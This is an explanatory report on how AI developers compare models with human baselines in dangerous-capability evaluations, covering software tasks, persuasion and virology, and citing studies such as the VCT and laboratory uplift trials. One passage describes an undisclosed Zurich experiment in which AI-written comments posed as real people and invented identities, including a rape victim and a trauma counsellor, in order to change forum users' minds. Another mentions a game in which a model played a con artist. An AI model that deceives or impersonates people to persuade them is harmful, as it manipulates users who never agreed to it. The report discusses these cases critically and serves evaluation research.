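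Evaluators face a similar choice when a paid participant fails a task. METR estimates how long software tasks take people and uses those times to measure how long a task AI models can complete. METR (2026) left failed attempts out of its time estimates because, it said, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. That is defensible, but it also excludes people who failed because the task was too hard. METR said that different conventions for human times could change its results by a factor of more than 1.25.

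Volunteers also select themselves. People who post on a debating forum, such as the ChangeMyView users in an early OpenAI persuasion test, choose which arguments to join. They may write about what they know best or just have time to spare, so it's hard to tell which group of people their scores represent.

Specialest baselines are hard to set because expertise can be very specific to a particular setting. METR paid skilled contractors to fix problems in its own software and compared them with the people who maintained it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Both groups were professional programmers, but the maintainers already knew the code. A model could look very fast compared with the contractors but slow compared with the maintainers.

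A group of experts can also do better than nearly all its members. On OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge about creating biological threats, which covers things people usually learn only by working in a field, the 80th-percentile expert scored 63%. Every model tested beat that score, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. The 63% is more relevant to an attacker who works alone, but a well-funded programme could employ several experts and let them confer.

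The right group therefore depends on the threat, and sometimes evaluators can't assemble it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. If there were 300, then to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of them were better than the model, evaluators would have to test more than 50, even if the model beat every one. A company is unlikely to persuade that many of them to take a test.

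### Unequal conditions

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It says evaluators should always score answers the same way, but the conditions under which models answer may differ if the aim is to find out the best each can do. The guidance is about comparing models with one another, but the distinction between scoring and conditions is just as useful for comparing them with people. If safety evaluators give a model good tools and several attempts and then report a percentile, the people it is compared with should also have had a fair chance to do their best.

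Giving a model extra attempts can reverse how it ranks against a person. A common measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@12 is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. A person who solves the problem 40% of the time on the first try is four times as reliable as the model, but looks much worse when compared with its pass@12. For the hacking puzzles in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI ran the model 16 times on each puzzle and reported pass@12. It avoided this problem by comparing the results with its own thresholds and earlier models rather than with a single human try. Even where pass@12 is a poor basis for a percentile, it may be a good measure of danger, because real attackers can often try repeatedly too.

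Factors other than skill can also lower people's scores. On METR's tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Bored or badly paid participants may also give up early. But evaluators sometimes give people an advantage by letting experts answer only the questions that suit them, while the model has to answer everything, as in the virology test that Anthropic and OpenAI both cite.

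*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, shows how much work a fair comparison can take. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to its tasks, many of them recently at leading AI companies and universities, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reviewing the relevant field before seeing the task. At least two experts then attempted each task, with the same computing power, time limit and AI coding assistant. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, because the test was meant to measure that skill.

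TasteVal then used the best human attempt at each task as the expert baseline. This standard is demanding, but less so than "best" might suggest, because the better of two randomly chosen experts is, on average, at the 67th percentile of experts. Across many tasks, however, the baseline combines the results of whoever did best on each one, so no single expert may be able to match it.

### What developers should report

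Published baselines are often less careful than this. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on measurement theory and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report human baselines. They turned the recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 baselines. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and AI, although developers often describe their models as "super-human".

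McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) draw on that work in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Citing Wei and colleagues, they warn about small samples, biased recruitment and tests shortened to save money on human participants. They also recommend power calculations, which work out in advance how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. STREAM sets two levels of disclosure.

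| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Number, qualifications and, for experts, field | How evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Their scores | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for choosing those statistics, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Their conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent on a typical question, and any problems such as poor motivation |
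| No human baseline | A reason for its absence, and another way to interpret the model's score | Details that support the reason, and a justification of the alternative |

These rules would have made OpenAI's 36.4% threshold easier to interpret. In describing TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI reports how many experts took part and that they had PhDs, but not how much time they were given, what they could look up or whether they were rewarded for good scores. The threshold is a low bar if the experts were rushed and had no reference material, but if they had plenty of time and references, it means the questions are extremely hard.

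STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could earn full credit for honestly describing a bad baseline. That would still be useful, because readers could discount the baseline. STREAM also allows for cases where a human baseline is impossible or pointless, such as when the work would be illegal or weaker models already score far above experts. In those cases, developers can ask a panel of experts to decide in advance what score would be worrying. They can also compare a model with other models, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can hide a gradual rise to a dangerous level, a problem that Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline avoids.

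### When a rough baseline is good enough

A large, carefully matched trial before every release would be slow and expensive, and it is often unnecessary, because a rough baseline is enough when the gap between the model and the people is larger than any plausible error in the comparison. Five students were enough to show that GPT-5 was probably better than the average student at detective puzzles, but too few to show how GPT-4.1 compared.

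Error in a baseline can come from the choice of people as well as from chance. METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who know the code, so a model twice as fast as the contractors might still be much slower than the maintainers. A model 100 times as fast as the contractors would be faster than both groups, and it would be reasonable to conclude this from only a handful of contractors, provided that the work was of similar quality.

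It also helps to know whether the baseline is likely to be too low or too high. McCaslin and colleagues point out that poorly motivated people produce an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Scoring below such a baseline is stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability, because better-motivated people would have beaten it by more, but evaluators learn much less when a model scores above it. Beating a deliberately tough baseline, such as TasteVal's, is good evidence that a model outperforms most experts, but falling short of it isn't good evidence that the model is weaker than most of them.

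A rough baseline of ordinary specialists can't show whether a model meets a threshold that refers to the world's best, however large the gap between the model's score and the baseline. Evaluators need either a baseline that includes some of the world's best or a different kind of evidence.

Rough baselines may also be more useful for predicting when models will reach human level than for deciding whether a particular model has. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses METR's human data to estimate the longest tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 could keep pace with people. Its author concedes in a comment that the people were not especially well motivated. If better incentives would have made them about twice as good on the longest tasks, the estimate falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. Yet the projected date at which AI reaches human level moves only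 from early to late 2026, because models were improving so quickly. A developer could allow for an error of several months by preparing safeguards early, but could learn almost nothing from such an uncertain estimate about whether Opus 4.5 itself had passed human level.

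## Does out-persuading most people make a model dangerous?

In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI used a human percentile to help judge whether its models were too persuasive to release. It compared them with people who argue on an internet forum and published the results with each major release. It stopped treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk in April 2025. Researchers have since found much stronger evidence that AI can out-persuade people, including experts. But they have also found that most of the effect fades and that it depends on getting people to talk.

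### A percentile from a debating forum

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with 4 million members. A user posts an opinion with reasons, and others try to change the user's mind. The user marks any reply that succeeds with a "delta".

In the system card for its model o1, OpenAI (2024) explained how it turned the forum into a test. It collected existing posts and persuasive human replies to them, and prompted its models to reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read each post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 of these evaluations, OpenAI calculated how often a random AI reply would get a higher grade than a random human one, and reported this win rate as a percentile.

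Persuasion scores rose quickly and then levelled off. GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, scored at the 38th percentile of Reddit users, o1-mini at the 77th and o1 in the high 80s (Ars Technica, 2025, *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*). In January 2025, OpenAI (2025) put o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentiles, level with o1 and the older GPT-4o. It reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for scores well above the 95th percentile, which no model reached.

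OpenAI measured how its models ranked among replies, not among the people who wrote them, so the headline doesn't quite match the measurement. It is also unclear whether the models beat the forum's most successful arguments or only its ordinary ones, because OpenAI called the replies "persuasive" without explaining how it chose them.

A bigger weakness is that evaluators rated how persuasive the replies were, but a reply didn't have to change anyone's mind to score well. For example, one post argued that guests should take their shoes off at the door. An evaluator could give a reply to it full marks for persuasiveness without changing their own view about shoes.

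### What the percentile could show about risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels of persuasion risk. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was High or lower.

| Level | What the model's content can do | What a ChangeMyView score could show |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade as well as a low-quality article | A very low score would fit this level |
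| Medium | Persuade as well as typical human writing, or a conversation with a random person | A score around 50 would fit, if the forum's replies are typical |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | A low score is some evidence against it, but a high score can't establish it |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Almost nothing, because nobody in the test acts |

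The test was of little use for distinguishing Medium from High, the most important line for releases. A person who changes a whole country usually has an audience, a reputation and years in which to use them, but beating every reply on ChangeMyView would have shown only that a model could write very good forum replies. The 95th-percentile line did not correspond to any of the four levels.

OpenAI said it rated o1 and o3-mini Medium because they wrote about as persuasively as people but did not outperform top human writers. The percentile gives some support to the claim about top writers. But it is odd to describe models that won 80% to 90% of their comparisons with people as only about as persuasive as people.

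The framework's reasoning also made the exact percentile less important. OpenAI worried that a model would make all persuasive content up to its own level almost free to produce. At the Medium risk level, this would be like hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". A campaign that floods a forum with decent arguments gains little from raising each one from the 85th percentile to the 95th.

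In its next two system cards, OpenAI moved away from the percentile. Deep research, a tool that writes long reports, scored in the same band as the other models in February 2025, but OpenAI considered it ill-suited to mass persuasion because it was slow and needed a lot of computing power. The company also said it was rethinking its approach, since real risk also depended on personalisation, distribution and repeated exposure. The influence operations it had caught often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance.

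Later that month, OpenAI left ChangeMyView out of its report on GPT-4.5 and included results from two games between AI models. In one, GPT-4.5 played a con artist and got money from GPT-4o in 57% of conversations, often by asking for only $2 or $3 of the $100 GPT-4o held. OpenAI again rated the risk Medium, this time without a human baseline.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Under the version of the framework that took effect in April 2025, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks needed solutions "at a systemic or societal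 level". It would instead rely on usage rules, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigating misuse.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the decision was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion might be far more dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian rule. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks just as their models approached them. But an AI safety researcher who asked not to be named found the change reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test before release and its harms are less clear-cut than those of a biological weapon.

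In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Mowshowitz could find only one criterion that would exclude persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He objected that people might be unable to undo persuasion once it had begun, because they would no longer want to. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among its "research categories", a list of risks that need more study before the company can track them.

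OpenAI was right that grading forum replies before release revealed little about influence campaigns. That was a reason to replace the test, but OpenAI also removed the persuasion category. Mowshowitz's argument is strongest for models near the old Critical level. No published result put a model near that level, but the ChangeMyView test could not have detected such a model.

European rules have since led OpenAI to address the subject again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its obligations under EU and Californian law, covers harmful manipulation. The framework sets risk tiers for the other three risks it lists, but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

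### The undisclosed experiment on ChangeMyView

While OpenAI was using old posts from the forum, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI arguments on its users without telling them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary people. For some replies, an AI first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past comments.

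The outcome was more realistic than OpenAI's because the people who held the opinions decided whether to award a delta. In a draft they later decided not to publish, the researchers reported that personalised replies from the models earned deltas about 18% of the time, compared with about 3% for replies from people. They placed the personalised replies at the 99th percentile of the forum's users and said that this approached thresholds that experts associate with existential risk. One of the models they used was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had placed between the 80th and 90th percentiles.

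The 99th percentile result reflects more than skill at argument. Some of the AI accounts invented life stories to suit the discussion, claiming to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, which an honest human user couldn't do. Many users also reply casually, without trying hard to win a delta. Even if the result is accurate, it comes from a forum whose members post because they are willing to be persuaded, so it is weak evidence about existential risk.

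When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, they objected that users had not consented, that the accounts had impersonated vulnerable people, and that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment for harm and that telling users would have spoiled the experiment. Reddit threatened legal action, and the university said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly. Studying AI persuasion this way meant deceiving people, which helps explain why good evidence from real settings is scarce.

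Personalisation had also helped AI in a study that participants had agreed to join. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal data about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64.4% of the debates that did not end in a tie.

### Beating champions and fundraisers

The best current comparison measures changes in opinion and uses much stronger human opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political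 topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
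| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a new member of any of these groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of doing so. That would put AI above the 99.9th percentile even of elite debaters, but its average lead over them was only 4.6 points on a 100-point scale.

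A modest lead can produce such an extreme percentile because persuaders within each group differed very little. The standard deviation between them averaged about 0.7 points across the groups, so a model that is a few points better passes nearly everyone. A percentile gives the model's rank, but harm depends on how much more the model changes people's minds, which a percentile doesn't measure.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37. Across all the groups, those that made more claims changed opinions more.

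In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. That makes the AI about three times as effective. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quoted an earlier version of the paper that put it at "nearly 3x".)

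*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But a model that is better at changing opinions isn't necessarily better at changing what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two effects were uncorrelated and conversations full of information produced less political action. A percentile for one effect therefore can't be used as a measure of the other.

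### From a conversation to an election

An influence campaign has to reach people, hold their attention and keep them persuaded until they vote. Suppose a campaign in a hypothetical electorate of 10 million contacts 2 million people, and one in 20 agrees to a long chat, giving 100,000 conversations. Suppose also, generously, that each point of average opinion change wins the campaign one more vote per 100 conversations.

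When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. At those rates, the AI campaign would gain 12,900 votes from conversations on election day, or 1,900 from conversations months earlier. Human persuaders would gain 7,300 or 400. A human campaign that got twice as many people to talk on election day would gain 14,600, more than the AI campaign. Any of these totals could decide a very close election, but how many people talk and when they do so matter at least as much as who is more persuasive.

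Getting people's attention is probably the hardest part. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long text conversations like the ones they studied are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They add that digital messages tend to vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models told to argue for one side clearly changed people's positions, but that ordinary informative conversations had no measurable effect. A model's persuasiveness in a dedicated debate is therefore a poor guide to its influence in everyday use. Campaigns could replace conversations with written messages, which require less effort from people but are also less persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single AI-written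 message.

How much of the persuasive effect remains depends on when researchers measure it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained after a month, compared with roughly a seventh after 5 to 10 months in the newer study. This makes AI persuasion more worrying in the last weeks before a vote than in the years between elections, unless people talk with the same system repeatedly.

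These experiments measured one persuader at a time, but voters in a contested election hear from several sides. If rival campaigns use equally good AI, much of its advantage over human persuaders may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI could then gain influence, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. People can also learn to resist, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even modest instruction helped.

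People may be worse at protecting themselves from false claims. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied. A dishonest campaign would therefore lose little by inventing evidence. Persuasion can also do good, and chatbots have led people to question conspiracy theories. But a percentile doesn't show whether the model was arguing for something true or false.

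Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-written has not been found to make them less persuasive. Disclosure still lets people refuse to talk to an AI, a choice that users in the Zurich experiment never had.

### How developers test manipulation now

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing additional expected harm at severe scale. The definition doesn't mention human persuaders, so outperforming a debate champion is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching the level.

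*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Google DeepMind, 2026) tested manipulation in conversations about public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. It compared people who talked with a model to people who read static information cards. This comparison measures the model's effect beyond that of reading, which is closer to uplift than to a rank among human persuaders. The results differed between topics, so a test on political opinions can't show how well a model would manipulate someone's investment decisions.

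Anthropic's manipulation test, which gave an inconclusive result for Mythos 5.1, uses simulated people as targets. This avoids deceiving real people, but evaluators could convert the score to a human percentile only if people tried to persuade the same simulated targets.

A percentile among persuaders would be less informative than one in biology because persuasion isn't a rare skill. Governments and companies have long been able to hire competent writers and canvassers, so a model that outperforms them doesn't give attackers a new ability. But attackers often lacked enough workers to hold millions of separate conversations, and a model only as persuasive as an average person could remove that limit. A useful human baseline would therefore be a campaign run by people. Evaluators would compare it with a campaign run by a model, measuring how many people each reached and how many still held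 the new opinion weeks later.

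## Does outscoring virologists mean a model can help make a biological weapon?

In a study in a real laboratory, beginners who were given AI models finished the work no more often than beginners who had only the internet, even though one of the models had already outscored most virologists. The study used earlier models, and the best ones now score almost three times as high as the average virologist on the best-known virology test. A high rank among virologists should be better evidence of danger than a high rank in persuasion, because virology is a much rarer skill.

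### A test built from failed experiments

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a person or model can work out why a virology experiment went wrong and what to do next. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, describes how it made the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research, and nearly six years on average, and asked them for problems from their own laboratory work. Sixty-eight experts wrote more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio discarded any that non-experts could answer with a web search. It kept 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

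The questions cover methods that could serve both medicine and weapons work, and some closely related methods. SecureBio left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. It stresses that the test does not measure hazard as such, because researchers use all of these methods every day for good purposes.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each question describes a laboratory scenario and lists four to ten statements about it. An answer earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Suppose a question has seven statements and a test-taker has the same independent chance of judging each one correctly. A person who judges 81% of statements correctly will get all seven right 23% of the time (0.81^7), while a model that judges 93% correctly will do so 60% of the time. Those results are close to the actual scores of virologists and the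 best current models, so a threefold gap on this test could come from a much smaller gap in judging individual statements.

SecureBio set the human baseline by giving each virologist a subset of questions matched to the specialties they had named. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model in spring 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test. Those scores cover different sets of questions, but SecureBio also compared o3 with the virologists on the matched subsets, and it outscored 94% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked at the 81st percentile and an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the 75th. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist.

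SecureBio was surprised by how poorly the experts did. Each answer key represents what a few virologists agreed on, and individual virologists often failed to find that answer. SecureBio's explanation is that models learn from the writing of a whole field and so come close to its pooled opinion. The percentile compares a model only with experts working alone, whereas in a real laboratory a virologist who got stuck would ask a colleague.

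### Where scores stand in late 2026

According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the VCT, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. The newer model also did modestly better on a test about human pathogens but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability.

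The percentile could barely reflect the rise from 44% to 61%. The baseline included 36 virologists, according to OpenAI's card, so o3 had outscored about 34 of them. A later model could outscore at most two more, however much better it was.

A high score could also come from shortcuts, which are ways of finding the right answer without the knowledge being tested. In a multiple-choice test, for example, true statements might be longer or more carefully qualified than false ones. SecureBio describes its updated version of the test, VCT-v2, as "more shortcut-resistant". GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on the update. If either model had relied heavily on shortcuts that the update removed, its score should have fallen, unless the new questions were easier in some other way. The matching scores are good evidence that the models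 know a lot of practical virology.

### OpenAI's expert baselines

OpenAI uses the VCT and three other tests to judge whether a model has reached its High level in biology, at which the model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. It compares the model with the 80th-percentile expert on three of the four tests. On the fourth, it compares the model with the score that experts would get if they always gave their group's most common answer.

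| Test | What it asks | Experts | OpenAI's line | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as wrong | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Why a virology experiment failed | 36 virologists | 31% (80th percentile) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | How to fix a glaring error in a published procedure | 19 PhD scientists | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
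| Tacit knowledge | Things people usually learn only by doing the work | Not stated | 80% (consensus) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | How to fix a subtle error in an unpublished procedure | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The human baselines are less exact than they look. OpenAI estimated the 80th-percentile score on the VCT as 31% by rounding the 30.8% scored by the virologist at the 78th percentile. In 2025, OpenAI described the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA as a consensus score and gave the median expert's score as 42%. In its 2026 system cards, it describes the same 54% as the 80th percentile. One of these descriptions is wrong unless the consensus score happened to equal the 80th-percentile score.

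The result on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. The two scores imply that GPT-6 Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. The model is well above the line if refusals count as correct, which is how OpenAI scores them to be cautious, but well below it if they count as wrong. If the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, it would score 86% (38 out of 44), which is still above the line, so OpenAI's method probably gives the right result here.

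The exception is ProtocolQA, on which GPT-6 Astra is about level with the median expert, although it scores far above the 80th-percentile expert on the VCT. Written answers can't fully explain this, because TroubleshootingBench requires them too. The 80th-percentile expert scored higher on ProtocolQA than on TroubleshootingBench, while the model scored lower. Questions that are difficult for people are evidently not always difficult for models. A developer that used only one of these tests could place the same model among the best experts or in the middle of the group, depending on the test.

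GPT-6 Astra crossed three of the four lines, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. The decision rests on OpenAI's hypothesis that learning laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, is one of the main obstacles for a novice. OpenAI says that trials in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

OpenAI is also considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because they may be saturated, meaning that scores no longer separate models. Saturation would be surprising at TroubleshootingBench's score of 48%, but a test can stop being useful well below 100% if the remaining questions have disputed or faulty answers. SecureBio found a few VCT questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key.

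### Beginners in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI, followed by up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

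The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, with the filters for dangerous biology turned off. At the start, these included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week.

The tasks represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

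Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, that interval gives a success rate with AI of anywhere from under 2% to about 17%, so the trial did not show that AI makes no difference.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Their trial was large enough to detect a gap of that size, but too small to detect a modest gap between two very low rates. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

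Other results suggest a small benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success, but it is unlikely to have quadrupled it.

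The participants' records suggest why the models didn't help more. For assembling DNA, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used AI heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used it lightly. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, and the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

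Beginners in this trial had access to o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on the VCT, but they still gained little. The VCT result was correct, but it was a poor predictor of what a beginner could do with the model.

### Beginners at a computer

A second trial with models from the same period found a large effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio in which people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked through eight sets of biology problems on a computer. Some had AI models, and the others had only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

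Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions, switching between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks that involved coding. Each worked either with AI or without it. Participants had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Zhang and colleagues report that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer, so it is a little larger than the ratio of the success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. Starting from 5%, the interval corresponds to accuracy about 2.4 to 5.3 times as high.

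On the VCT, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while virologists scored 22.2%. With AI, beginners also beat the experts on the human pathogens test, by 41.3% to 31.0%, but lost to them on molecular biology, by 25.3% to 32.5%. These comparisons probably favor the beginners somewhat, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult AI or colleagues. The beginners' results are still remarkable, given that some of them had studied philosophy.

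On most of the tests, a model working alone did better than a beginner working with models. Beginners sometimes ignored good answers or chose badly between conflicting ones, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. On these tests, Zhang and colleagues therefore came close to measuring the models' ability a second time, with scores that the beginners often lowered.

### Why the two trials disagree

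Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two trials' results. The range for a typical laboratory task, 0.74 to 2.62 times, barely overlaps with the 2.4 to 5.3 times implied by the computer trial. The trials also used much the same models, so the difference probably comes from the type of work.

Participants in the computer trial only had to give a correct answer, which they could copy from a model, while those in the laboratory had to follow it with several days' work with living cells, where any step could go wrong. For each question in the computer trial, an expert had also already noticed the problem, chosen the relevant details and described them in technical language. Hong and colleagues point out that a beginner may not know what to ask next or be able to tell when a model's reply is wrong or incomplete.

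Measured uplift also depends on what the comparison group had to work with, and good teaching material makes it smaller. The computer trial included one long virology task on which AI gave no advantage. People without it scored 58.2% and people with it scored 53.4%. Both groups had received the published paper the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed most of what the models could have added. YouTube may also have reduced the uplift in the laboratory, because a video can show how to handle cells better than text can describe it.

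An improvement in one step of a long process is also hard to detect from the number of people who finish. If AI raised the success rate for growing cells from 55.3% to 68.8%, as in the trial, but left the other core tasks as hard as before, completions would rise by a factor of 1.24. The internet group had five completions, so the expected gain is about one more person, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

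Neither trial shows what the models of late 2026 could do for a beginner. SecureBio's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra are 17 points above o3's original score on the VCT, and beginners have had another year of practice with AI. But the trials show that a model can score well above most experts while its effect on beginners ranges from very large to hardly detectable, depending on whether they have to write an answer or produce a result.

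### What experts expected

Turning a test result into a level of danger requires an estimate of how much the tested ability raises the chance of an attack. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute collected such estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports their estimates of the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people.

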